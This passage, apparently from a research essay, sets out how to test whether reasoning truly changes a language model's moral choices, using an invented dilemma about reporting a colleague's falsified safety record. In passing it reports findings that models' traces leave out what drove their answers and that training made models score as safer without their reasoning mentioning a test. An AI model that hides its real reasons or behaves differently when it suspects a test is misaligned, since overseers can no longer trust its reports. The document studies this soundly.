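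The two tasks also began with different instructions. An instruction to consider what is at stake may push a model toward the norm before it has written anything, as the instruction to deliberate often did in Yuan and colleagues' honesty dilemmas. A limit of 64 tokens already produced a 20.5-point drop with Llama-3.1, more than half of the full effect, but had no clear effect with OLMo-3. Forcing early answers, as Yuan and colleagues did, would show how much of the drop requires any reasoning.

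One part of the study resembles the test of adding a reason. Reblitz-Richardson began OLMo-3's restatement with a sentence that named the norm but did not reason about it. This sentence alone produced 2.5 of the 7.7 points, about a third of the effect, with an uncertainty range of 18% to 64%. Here too, the sentence may have worked only as a hint.

One possible reason for refusing to falsify the waiting time is that the bonus is a temptation to resist. That reason doesn't apply when there is no bonus, but moral reasoning reduced norm-breaking by almost the same proportion in versions of the scenarios without the incentive. OLMo-3's probability of norm-breaking after moral reasoning was 72% of its probability after a restatement when there was an incentive, and 73% when there wasn't. The figures for Llama-3.1 were 30% and 32%. Resistance to temptation therefore can't explain most of the effect,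 though it could still explain a modest part.

#### When the rule causes harm

In nearly all of those scenarios, the option that followed the norm was also the less harmful one. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude and GPT models write more scenarios to separate following the norm from reducing harm, and kept 264. In each, a written rule requires approval before acting, and someone who isn't present will suffer a loss if the tested model waits for it. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which respects the rule but happens too late to prevent the loss.

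Reasoning made all three models less likely to prevent the loss. With reasoning, OLMo-3 followed the rule more often, and Llama-3.1 contacted the approver more often. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with reasoning. It switched directly between breaking and following the rule in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of them it switched to following the rule.

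The effect on Llama-3.1 was about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios, so the harm may have had some influence on that model's choices. The two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, which makes this comparison uncertain. All of the new scenarios involve approval rules, and a model might respond differently to other norms.

These results suggest another explanation for the plant case, which is that reasoning may have made the model more obedient to written rules. A false safety record both breaks a rule and endangers people, so either greater obedience or greater concern for safety would make the model report more often. To distinguish them, the researcher could have the plant's rules require the manager's approval before staff pass on what a colleague told them in confidence, in a case where the manager is away for a week and the valve could fail today. If reasoning now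 moves the model toward silence, its original shift probably came from rule-following, even if the trace was mostly about injured workers.

### An internal leaning that shapes the reasoning

The trace and the answer may also have a common cause inside the model. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older model without built-in reasoning. They had the model judge 175 statements about values and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. The direction in which those numbers varied most separated the statements the model supported from those it opposed. A statement's position along that direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision. The same direction also separated true from false simple factual statements.

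Lu and colleagues then pushed the model's activity along this direction while it reasoned. When they pushed toward the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, the model wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, it wrote about their differences when pushed toward "no" and about their shared classification when pushed toward "yes". On controversial statements, the push changed the stance of both the reasoning and the final answer, but changed the answer more.

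At the strongest push toward opposing a statement, the researchers still classified 66.7% of the arguments as sound, compared with 36.7% at the strongest push toward support. So a sound argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the model reached the conclusion through that argument.

The invented model could work the same way. It might lean toward reporting before it writes anything, then mention the workers because they support that answer. Removing the mention of the workers from the trace would then make little difference, since the model would still lean toward reporting.

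An artificial push shows that an internal leaning *can* steer the reasoning, but not how much it does so in ordinary runs. To test whether the leaning affects the answer mainly through the written reasoning, the researcher can have the model write traces under a push toward silence and then answer without the push. Suppose the push, when applied throughout, raises the share of runs in which the model keeps the secret from 25% to 60%. If the pushed traces alone raise the share to 55%, most of the effect passes through the text. If they raise it to only 30%, most of the effect bypasses the text. Lu and colleagues found some signs of a bypass, since the push sometimes produced correct reasoning followed by an answer that contradicted it.

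### What traces leave out

A trace can influence an answer and still omit other influences on it. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the push was a large part of why the model answered as it did, but the trace gave facts about toads. The swap experiments can't detect such omissions because they test only the influence of what the trace contains.

*MOREBENCH* offers a second argument that traces are moderately faithful. Across 14 models, those with higher-scoring traces tended to have higher-scoring final responses, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation is not statistically significant, and it falls to 0.21 without a correction for length. It also compares the general quality of models' writing, and a model could write excellent traces and responses even if something other than its stated reasons determined every choice.

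The wider evidence from 2025 is mixed. *MOREBENCH* cites Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* among studies in which traces did not reflect what was happening inside the model. It also cites work by the research organisation METR as evidence that traces are informative, particularly on hard tasks where a model needs the text as working memory. A model may need that memory to weigh a long list of moral considerations, but may not need it to choose between two familiar options. More recent work on evaluation awareness, described earlier, found that training could make models score as safer without their reasoning mentioning a test.

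The researcher can measure how often the traces omit an influence by adding one herself. Suppose she adds to the prompt that the office manager dislikes the colleague, which is no reason to report him, and the share of reasoned runs that keep the confidence falls from 25% to 10%. The remark then changed the choice in at least 15 runs out of 100. If only 5 traces in 100 mention the manager's dislike, the influence appears in the traces of at most a third of the runs it changed. She shouldn't trust the same model's traces to reveal influences she didn't add.

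### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

Most tests of moral competence don't address these questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Researchers evaluated models' verdicts in all but one, but asked for any justification in only 33. Snoswell and colleagues argue that the quality of the reasoning deserves more attention, partly because reasonable people can disagree about the verdict.

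*MOREBENCH* scores models' reasoning traces using 23,018 criteria that experts wrote for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. For a dilemma about a climber with early altitude sickness, a trace earns points for considering that his condition could endanger the rest of the team and loses points for recommending that they leave him behind. Models did well at avoiding harmful advice and did worst at explaining how the considerations fit together.

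A score for the quality of a model's reasoning doesn't show whether that reasoning produced the answer. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. The scoring is meant not to favour either side of a dilemma, so it can't show whether a model reached its conclusion through the argument or attached the argument to a conclusion it already had.

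The scores are a reason to keep traces separate from the explanations that models give with their answers. Traces scored 55.0 on average, and final responses scored 72.3. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 36.1 and 74.3. Some of this difference comes from length, and Gemini's visible trace is only a summary. But final responses often contain considerations that don't appear in the visible trace. In the plant example, the model might not mention the workers' lack of consent until the explanation it writes after choosing to report.

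## Whether the model endorses its new answer

Suppose the researcher has shown that the danger to the workers, as the model described it in its trace, caused the model to switch from keeping the confidence to reporting. A sceptic can still say that reasoning is one more influence on the output, and that the reasoned answer represents the model's values no better than the direct one. One way to respond is to ask the model, separately, which of the two answers it should stand by, and to count the answer it picks as the one it endorses.

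### Frankfurt's higher-order desires

The idea that endorsement marks out a person's real values draws heavily on Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; also in Watson's anthology *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt distinguishes people's first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from their second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have a certain first-order desire.

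Someone with a second-order desire wants to have a certain desire, but may not want to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt then compares two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt says this addict identifies himself with that desire and so makes it more truly his own, even though he keeps taking the drug. The second addict doesn't care which desire moves him, and Frankfurt calls someone like this a wanton.

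A wanton can reason well. He may deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether he wants to have those desires. A long and careful trace about the falsified record could be deliberation of this kind, so on Frankfurt's view it wouldn't show that the model cares whether safety or loyalty decides the case. A separate judgment in favour of reporting comes closer to what Frankfurt had in mind.

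Endorsing an answer differs slightly from Frankfurt's volitions, which concern desires. The model might endorse reporting only because it suspects it is being tested, so the researcher should also ask it which consideration ought to have decided the case.

### Why a higher-order attitude needs its own authority

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why anyone should care more about his second-order volitions than his other desires. They are desires too, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order volitions, not caring which of them won, and a third-order volition would raise the same question again.

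Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go any higher. If the commitment is what matters, the higher orders aren't needed, because someone can commit himself directly to a course of action.

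Watson instead separates desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, although he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, produces his judgment about what to do all things considered. His motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move him. When the two conflict, he does something he doesn't think is worth doing. Watson also thinks that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which desire should move them, and that their second-order volitions follow from the answer.

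The objection applies directly to language models. A model's endorsement is another output of the same model, and sampling, wording, option order and habit can affect it just as they affected the original choice. The endorsement doesn't have more authority than that choice just because it is a judgment about it.

Watson's account suggests some conditions for giving an endorsement more weight. He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends they would put forward in a cool moment and without self-deception, which is close to Rawls's idea of a considered judgment. He also says we should doubt that an evaluation is someone's own if it never inclines them to act. In the plant example, a model that endorses reporting should therefore report at least some of the time.

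He notes that some desires influence a person's judgment only while the person feels them. A model's endorsement would be similar if it disappeared once the model's reasoning trace was no longer in its context. Upbringing can also leave people with attitudes that they express in moral language but no longer accept, such as an aversion to all divorce. A developer could likewise train a model to reply that safety comes first, and the model might then say so whenever someone asks what it endorses.

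In his introduction to the anthology, Watson raises a further problem about where such attitudes come from. Society has conditioned the citizens of *Brave New World* to want what they want, yet they might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He concedes that the problem affects his own account as much as Frankfurt's. Training shapes both a language model's choices and its judgments about those choices, so endorsement can show whether a value fits with the model's other judgments, but not that the value is independent of training.

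### Asking in the same conversation

The easiest method is to ask the model, after it answers, "Do you stand by this?" But its answer is then part of the text it is continuing, and agreeing is the obvious continuation.

Suppose the invented model answers yes 95% of the time when asked whether it endorses its answer, whichever answer it gave. Under direct answering, it then endorses keeping the confidence in 57% of all runs and reporting in 38%. With reasoning, the figures are about 24% and 71%. Each figure is the original choice share multiplied by 0.95, so the question adds no information.

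A model that often says no when asked whether it endorses its new answer is no easier to interpret. People tend to ask this question when they doubt an answer, so the model may take it as a hint that its answer is wrong. The question also prompts the model to reconsider, and such prompts made repeated answers less reliable in most of the models that Kour and colleagues tested.

### Showing both answers to fresh runs

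In a stronger design, the researcher writes out both answers, each with the best argument for it, and shows them to new runs of the model that have not yet answered the dilemma. The arguments are about the same length, and nothing indicates which answer came from reasoning. The answer that favors keeping the confidence appears first in half of the runs and second in the rest. The model judges directly in some runs and reasons before judging in others.

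Here is one possible result for the plant:

| How the model judges | Endorses keeping the confidence | Endorses reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 30% | 70% |
| With reasoning | 20% | 80% |

This is *one-sided endorsement*, since the model favours the new answer in both conditions. If the top row were 65% and 35%, the model would favour each condition's own answer, which is *mutual endorsement*. The model could also favour keeping the confidence in both conditions. In that case, reasoning would have led it to an answer it doesn't favour even when it reasons again.

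Mutual endorsement is weak evidence of anything, because we would also expect it if the model ignored both arguments. A model that just decided the dilemma again would pick reporting in 40% of direct runs and 75% of reasoned runs, and 100 runs in each condition are too few to reliably distinguish those figures from 35% and 80%. The informative number in the table is the 70%, which is 30 points, or more than four standard errors, higher than the model's direct choices would predict.

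The model may endorse reporting in 70% of runs only because the argument for reporting presumably mentions the pressure valve, which the model overlooked when it answered directly. The researcher should therefore measure the direct choices again with every fact from both arguments in the scenario. If the model now reports in about 70% of direct runs, the apparent endorsement was a comprehension effect. If it still keeps the confidence in 60% of them but endorses reporting in 70%, it acts against its own judgment, as Watson's squash player would if he swung the racquet.

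The two answers also have to conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a formal check for this and applies it to dilemmas from four classical works. A language model translates the situation and the two duties into logical statements, and a program then checks whether someone could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed. The plant dilemma fails this check if the colleague might still correct the record himself, because the model could then keep his secret and protect the workers. An even split in the model's endorsements might only reflect the possibility of doing both. The scenario should therefore state that he has refused to correct the record.

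### Models prefer their own answers

Even with the labels removed, a model may favour text that resembles its own, so the comparison may not be neutral. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in *STONIC*, using 5,144 situations from four sets of dilemmas. They tested 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings.

Each model first wrote a short answer explaining what should be done and why. Later it saw that answer next to a prewritten alternative, in both orders and without labels. A comparison scored +1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the alternative in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. Seventeen configurations produced enough usable answers to meet all the reporting criteria, and all 17 preferred their own answers. The median score was 0.79, and scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93.

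The scores are easier to read as percentages. Averaged over the two orders, the share of times that a model picks its own answer is:

own share = (1 + score) / 2

The median configuration therefore chose its own answer about 90% of the time, and the lowest about 75%.

This is a large effect, but it isn't necessarily a bias. If a model's answers express its values, it ought to prefer them to alternatives that came from elsewhere. The comparison also gave the model's own answer some advantages. That answer had to include a reason, whereas the alternatives in one of the four sets are short statements of an action. A free answer could also propose something that none of the alternatives allowed. Finally, the model had to choose the response closer to what it "would do or endorse", a phrase that combines the two things Watson separated.

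Other results in the study suggest that a model's preference for its own answer doesn't depend on shared values. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the models' ratings, choices and free answers on Schwartz's ten values. The value rankings in a model's free answers and in its ratings of the alternatives had a median correlation of only 0.43. Models often preferred their own answer even when its values differed from those they otherwise favoured.

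The study also tested a simpler kind of endorsement. The models separately rated how similar each alternative was to their own thoughts, and later chose between the alternatives. In the ten configurations that passed every check, the median model chose the option it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counting as half. Ratings therefore have some connection with choices, as Watson would require, but models sometimes choose against them. In one situation involving divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network. It then chose a different response every time that response was offered, in eight comparisons, and in its own free answer it recommended a divorce attorney.

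*GYROval* (2026) notes that STONIC excludes proprietary frontier models because its analysis of internal activity requires open weights. The effect could be much larger or smaller in those models.

In the plant test, the same model can write both arguments, which removes the most obvious source of its preference for its own writing. If the arguments have different authors, the researcher can run the test twice and swap which side the model wrote. Suppose the model's view of the case favours reporting by 0.85 in log-odds, and its preference for its own writing adds 1 to whichever side it wrote. It endorses reporting 86% of the time when it wrote the argument for reporting and 46% when it wrote the argument for keeping the confidence. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the preference and gives 0.85, or 70%. A researcher who tested only one arrangement would have found either strong endorsement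 or a near tie.

### Whether the answer survives a counterargument

Arguing against a model's answer could also test whether the model stands by it. In a small exploratory test, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen 2.5 72B answered ten yes-or-no dilemmas from philosophy three times each, then three more times after reading a strong counterargument. Mistral never changed its answer, while Llama changed in 5 of 30 runs and Qwen in 6.

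Two of the changes were complete reversals. Llama first answered in all three runs that an envoy should deceive an abandoned veteran to get his bow and end a war, then gave the opposite answer in all three after an argument about the veteran's dignity. Qwen also reversed completely on whether a reckless driver who kills someone deserves a harsher judgment than an equally reckless driver who doesn't. Even a model equally likely to give either answer would give three identical answers followed by three opposite ones only about 3% of the time, so these two reversals probably weren't chance, though a change in only one of three runs easily could be.

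The test doesn't show whether Mistral had firmer views or was just less responsive to its input. Resisting a counterargument is only good when the argument is weak, and the test included no weak counterarguments. It also included no arguments for the side that the model already favoured.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a larger set of materials. Three models generated 600 moral dilemmas, and 60 of them were selected for attempts at persuasion over several turns. Such repeated attempts are closer to how the colleague in the plant might plead with the model. But the conversation gradually fills with the model's own earlier answers and concessions, which brings back the problem with asking "Do you stand by this?"

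A single round is enough to compare the two answers, provided that the researcher challenges both. Suppose the invented model sticks to reporting in 80% of challenged runs and to keeping the confidence in only 30%, with or without reasoning, and the counterarguments are equally strong. After one challenge, the share of direct runs that keep the confidence is:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26

For reasoned runs, it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.2, or about 0.23. The gap between the conditions has shrunk from 35 points to 3.5, and the model now favours reporting in both. This would be a different kind of evidence for one-sided endorsement. If the model instead kept the usual answer for each condition, most of the gap would remain.

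### When any fluent argument would be enough

A model may endorse whichever answer comes with the better-written argument. *Consistency Is Not Validity* uses the phrase "decisive but pliable" to describe models trained on moral arguments with rewards they assign themselves. Such a model could endorse reporting in 90% of runs when given one pair of arguments, and endorse keeping the confidence in 90% of runs when given another.

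The researcher can look for this by varying how well each argument is written while keeping its reasons the same. The table shows how often two invented models would endorse reporting. In the first model, better writing shifts the log-odds by 2 and the content makes no difference. The second model leans toward reporting by 1.5 in log-odds, and better writing shifts this by only 0.5.

| Which argument has more polish | Follows polish | Leans toward reporting |
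|---|---|---|
| The one for reporting | 88% | 88% |
| Neither | 50% | 82% |
| The one for keeping the confidence | 12% | 73% |

If the researcher had used only her best argument for reporting and a clumsy one for the other side, she couldn't have told the models apart.

She should also include an answer that nobody ought to endorse, such as deleting the whole inspection log to hide the false entry. She presents the model with an elegant argument for deletion and a plain statement of the case for reporting. If the model endorses deletion in a large share of runs, she can conclude very little from its endorsement of reporting. The risk seems real, because in *MOREBENCH* an expert's argument for the opposite action changed most of the models' choices, though there the models saw only one side.

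### When the first argument decides

Option order affected the choices of all 18 configurations that qualified for that test in STONIC. Ten chose the first option more often and eight chose the second more often. The most affected configuration chose the first option about 66% of the time. Balancing the order stops this bias from favouring one answer overall, but the bias may then not show up in the average.

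Suppose two models each endorse reporting in 70% of runs. One does so in 72% when the argument for reporting comes first and 68% when it comes second. The other does so in 95% and 45%. Scoring the pairs as Chetvergov and colleagues did gives the same result for both, because the mean score depends only on the sum of the two shares:

score = share when first + share when second − 1

Both models score 0.4. The second endorses reporting only when the argument for it comes first, and otherwise slightly favours the colleague. The researcher should therefore give the results for each order separately and count reporting as endorsed only if it gets a majority in both.

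Dependence on order need not be a flaw in the model's reasoning, since Rawls allowed that even careful reflection may reach different conclusions from different starting points. But a model whose answer depends on order has no single answer it would endorse.

### What endorsement adds to the other tests

If the move toward reporting is stable across runs and wordings, fits the model's other choices, and depends on the danger described in the trace, the researcher has good evidence of a reasoned change. But she doesn't yet know how the model judges its old answer. If the endorsement is one-sided, the model judges reporting to be the better choice whether or not it reasons first, so when it answers directly and keeps the secret, it acts against its own judgment. That gives a developer who wants to train away the difference between the two conditions some reason to train toward reporting.

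Mutual endorsement gives no such guidance. Watson was inclined to think that a person with more than one standpoint has no standpoint at all if the split is severe enough. That seems too strong for a model whose answers in the two conditions differ on a few hard dilemmas and match on nearly everything else. But the developer still can't settle the question by asking the model, so she has to decide which standpoint she wants it to have.

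Endorsement can't make up for failing one of the other tests, because a habit of favouring reports, for example, could shape a model's endorsements as easily as its choices. The noticeboard case helps check for this. If the model endorses reporting the colleague as often in that case as in the valve case, it is endorsing reporting in general, and its arguments about safety have little effect on its endorsement.

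A model can also revise a value without endorsing the result, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on a desire he rejects. And it can endorse a mistake in both conditions, so even a clear one-sided result doesn't show whether the model should have reported its colleague.

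## Using the tests together on one changed answer

The invented model keeps its colleague's secret in 60% of runs when it answers directly and 25% when it reasons first. No single test can explain that shift, so the procedure below combines them. All results for the plant are invented, but the sample-size methods and the prices come from real studies.

### What each explanation predicts

The table uses the choice formula with the same settings as before. The mode effect in the last row pushes the model toward whatever a written rule requires. In the noticeboard case, the model keeps the confidence in 80% of direct runs. In the silence-rule case, staff may not pass on a confidence without the absent manager's approval, and the valve could fail today.

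| What reasoning changed | New runs and wordings | Cycles | Direct answers, danger stated | Noticeboard, with reasoning | Silence rule | Danger deleted from trace | Fresh runs endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of safety | Shift persists | No fixed change | 60% | 71% | Toward reporting | Back toward 60% | Either answer |
| Understanding | Shift persists | No fixed change | 25% | 80% | No shift | Back toward 60% | Reporting |
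| Noise (less) | Shift persists | Fewer | 60% | 95% | Toward reporting | Uncertain | Reporting |
| Response habit | Shift persists | No fixed change | 60% | 48% | Toward reporting | Stays near 25% | Either answer |
| Mode effect | Shift persists | No fixed change | 60% | 48% | Toward silence | Stays near 25% | Either answer |

All five explanations predict that the shift will persist in new runs and wordings, so those tests can't distinguish between them. The endorsement column is the least certain, because endorsements are also noisy and affected by the model's response habits.

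No single test separates a changed weight from a changed understanding. When a new sentence states the danger, the table predicts a direct-answer rate of 60% if the weight changed and 25% if the understanding changed. But the rate could also stay at 60% because the model overlooks the new sentence, as it overlooked the valve, or fall to 25% because the model takes the sentence as a hint. The researcher therefore also needs the model's danger ratings, which should match across the two conditions if only the weight changed.

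A changed weight and a changed habit are also hard to separate with one test. In the noticeboard case, a doubled weight for safety predicts 71% and a reversed habit predicts 48%, but the 71% assumes that the model rates the danger at 1. While reasoning, the model might infer that someone who backdates one inspection probably backdates others, and rate the danger at 2. A doubled weight would then predict 48% too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this as a general threat to experiments on language models, because a model may infer from one changed detail that related details have changed. Asking the model to rate the danger and also testing it with a secret that endangers nobody separates the two explanations, because only a reversed habit makes the model reveal that secret more often.

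The silence rule distinguishes the habit from this mode effect. A different mode effect, such as a push toward whichever option is easier to justify in writing, would need its own case, so a researcher can never rule out every mode effect.

### The order of work

Before collecting data, the researcher writes down her tests and the results that would count against each explanation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that she also disclose any prompts she tried and abandoned. If she wrote twelve versions of the plant dilemma and kept the one with the largest shift, readers need to know that.

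Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of runs needed in each condition to detect a difference between two shares:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the experiment detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. Distinguishing a share of 60% from one of 25% takes about 30 runs per condition, while distinguishing 60% from 50% takes nearly 390.

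Ten runs are often too few to detect even a large effect. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of which brands language models recommend, ten runs gave only 43% to 63% power to do so, and reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs.

Model calls are cheap. Madur made 3,000 in about an hour for roughly $30, or about a cent each. At that price, the 60 calls for the basic comparison cost less than a dollar, and the 780 needed to detect a ten-point shift cost about $8. Longer reasoning or a more expensive model would raise these figures, but for most of the tests the researcher's time costs more than the calls.

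| Step | Calls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate direct and reasoned runs, then repeat on another day | 120 | Almost none |
| State the danger, and ask for danger ratings | 120 | Writing a sentence and a question |
| Try five equivalent wordings | 300 | Checking that they are equivalent |
| Ask fresh runs which answer they endorse | 200 | Writing two equally good arguments |
| Test 64 new scenarios | 1,280 | Writing and checking the scenarios |
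| Edit 100 reasoning traces in four ways | 400 | Running an open-weight model |

If each new scenario has three options, she can also count cycles, at the price of extra calls.

She can stop early if the shift doesn't exceed the noise floor, because there is nothing to explain. If the shift disappears once the prompt states the danger, she may not need to write 64 scenarios. She should add runs where the result is ambiguous. Thirty runs per condition are enough to distinguish a gap that has closed from one that hasn't, but distinguishing direct answers of 25% from 41%, where the gap has closed only halfway in log-odds, takes about 135 per condition.

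### Why many scenarios are needed

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. One arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the other comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first kind, so they are enough if a developer cares only about what the model does in the plant dilemma. A claim that reasoning gives safety more weight covers safety dilemmas in general, so the developer would need to test others too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) likewise recommends treating test scenarios as a sample whenever the conclusion should extend to others of the same type.

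Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula that includes both kinds of noise. Miller wrote it for comparing two models, but it works equally well for one model with reasoning off and on:

number of scenarios = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

δ is the average shift the researcher wants to detect, and K is the number of runs per scenario in each condition. The variances σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much answers to the same scenario vary between runs, and ω² measures how much the true effect of reasoning varies between scenarios.

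Suppose she wants to detect an average shift of 10 points. The effect of reasoning has a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, so ω² is 0.04, and both σ² values are 0.2.

| Runs per scenario in each condition | Scenarios needed | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | 692 |
| 3 | 137 | 822 |
| 10 | 63 | 1,260 |
| 100 | 35 | 7,000 |

Even with unlimited runs, she would need 32 scenarios. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit in psychology, where an experiment's sample of stimuli limits how much power adding participants can provide.

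Ten runs per scenario is a reasonable compromise here, because writing a scenario takes longer than running a call. In practice she would not know the variances in advance, but *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes estimating them from a pilot of 100 items with ten runs each.

The scenarios also have to be reasonably independent. She might learn little more from fifty versions of the plant dilemma with different machines than from one. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. In Madur's data, three of the 21 disputed scenarios were variants of one case, and grouping related scenarios raised the p-value for greater agreement between models from 0.026 to 0.038.

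Testing more scenarios also produces more false positives. If reasoning has no effect and she tests 100 scenarios separately at the 5% level, about five will appear to show a shift. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives a similar example in which ten independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, have about a 22% chance of producing at least one.

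The simplest way to avoid this is to choose one main result in advance, such as the average shift across all the scenarios. If she wants to name the particular scenarios that changed, she can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Detecting a difference between 60% and 25% in each of 100 scenarios then takes about 73 runs per condition instead of 30. She could also use fresh runs to retest only the scenarios that seemed to change.

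### A shift that disappears when the danger is stated

Suppose the researcher runs each condition 100 more times and again finds that the model keeps the confidence in 60% of direct runs and 25% of reasoned runs. When she asks the model for the important facts, it mentions the valve in 12 of 30 direct answers and 29 of 30 reasoned ones. She then adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the valve is beside a busy workshop and could injure several people. The model now keeps the confidence in 27% of direct runs and 24% of reasoned runs.

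To check whether the mention of a valve worked only as a hint to report, she changes the sentence to say that the plant disconnected the valve last year. The share of answers that keep the secret rises to 85% in direct runs and 88% in reasoned runs. A hint would have pushed the answers toward reporting, so the model is responding to the danger.

She concludes that the changed answer is a comprehension effect, because the model gives safety the same weight with or without reasoning and usually missed the valve when it answered directly.

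The remaining gap is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 15, so some other cause could still account for up to 15 of the original 35 points. Four times as many runs would halve the interval's width. Editing traces would add little unless a clear gap remained.

### A shift that survives

In another hypothetical outcome, stating the danger has almost no effect. The model keeps the secret in 58% of direct runs and 24% of reasoned runs, although it rates the danger the same in both. The shift goes in the same direction under all five wordings. The researcher then tests 64 new scenarios, 16 at each of four levels of danger.

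| Danger | Direct answering | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 87% |
| 1 | 81% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 25% |
| 6 | 26% | 3% |

The shift is absent when there is no danger and grows, in log-odds, as the danger increases. With no danger, the model would keep the secret in about 99% of the reasoned runs if reasoning had only reduced the noise, and in about 60% if reasoning had reversed a habit.

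The direct answers also fall steeply as the danger rises. This means the danger already affected the model's choice before it reasoned, and reasoning increased that effect. If the model had noticed the danger but ignored it until it reasoned, the direct answers would have stayed roughly level.

She also tests 16 scenarios that set safety against an urgent production order. Reasoning moves the model toward safety there too, even where it had mostly carried out the order. The model still moves toward reporting under the silence rule, so obedience to written rules doesn't explain the shift.

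She still has to show that reasons caused the change. When she deletes the passages about the danger from the reasoning traces, the share of answers that keep the confidence rises from 25% to 50%. When she instead deletes passages of the same length about the plant's history, the share is 26%. An argument based on the busy workshop also has much less effect on the model's choice when the prompt describes the workshop as empty.

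She concludes that this is value revision in the narrow sense, because in each run reasons about the danger lead the model to give safety more weight relative to confidence. The deletion doesn't undo the whole shift, so something else may contribute to the rest.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose the shift is stable across hundreds of runs and fresh runs endorse reporting, but reasoning changes the answer only when the prompt says "keep your colleague's confidence", and not under four other wordings. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researcher measured stability with only one wording and probably used the same one to ask for an endorsement.

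She should check which answers differ from the rest. If the model reports in about 75% of runs under the other four wordings, with or without reasoning, then the direct answers to the original prompt are the exception. In that case, reasoning corrected instability in the direct answers, and the endorsement of reporting fits the model's other answers.

If the model instead keeps quiet in 60% of runs under the other four wordings, with or without reasoning, the reasoned answers to the original prompt are the exception. She should then ask what the model infers from the original wording and repeat the endorsement test with the other four. If the model's beliefs match across the wordings and it endorses reporting only under the original, its endorsement depends on the wording as much as its choice does, and stability and endorsement should not outweigh that dependence.

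A real experiment produced a conflict of this kind. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrowed tests that economists use to judge survey answers when nobody knows the true value. They had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at various annual costs. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes were perfectly stable but didn't respond to the price. It voted yes in all 600 runs of the first round, even at $3,000 a year, yet when asked for the most the household should pay, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650.

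The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of economic theory that Alexander and Kling could score, including the test that a household should pay at least as much for a larger improvement as for a smaller one. But their valuations averaged about four and six times the human estimates. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing shows that a model's valuations are coherent, not that they are correct, and note that a model could pass by applying a simple rule of thumb. The invented model could likewise pass the danger series by applying a rule such as "the greater the danger, the more reason to report", so the researcher also edits the traces.

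Alexander and Kling also found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o could reason before naming a maximum payment, their answers were 2.8 and 2.3 times as high as when they gave only a number. Alexander and Kling treat this as a reliability problem. To find out whether the models had come to value clean water more, they would have to check whether reasoning also raised the amounts in other environmental cases and whether the increase depended on the reasons in the trace.

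### Requiring every test or weighing them

The best argument for requiring every test is that each one addresses a different rival explanation. Testing five equivalent wordings can show that the word "confidence" didn't cause the shift, but it doesn't show whether the model understood the danger. If the shift disappears once the prompt states the danger, stability and endorsement can't make up for that failure. Fixing the requirement in advance also prevents the researcher from dismissing a failed test as unimportant after she sees the results.

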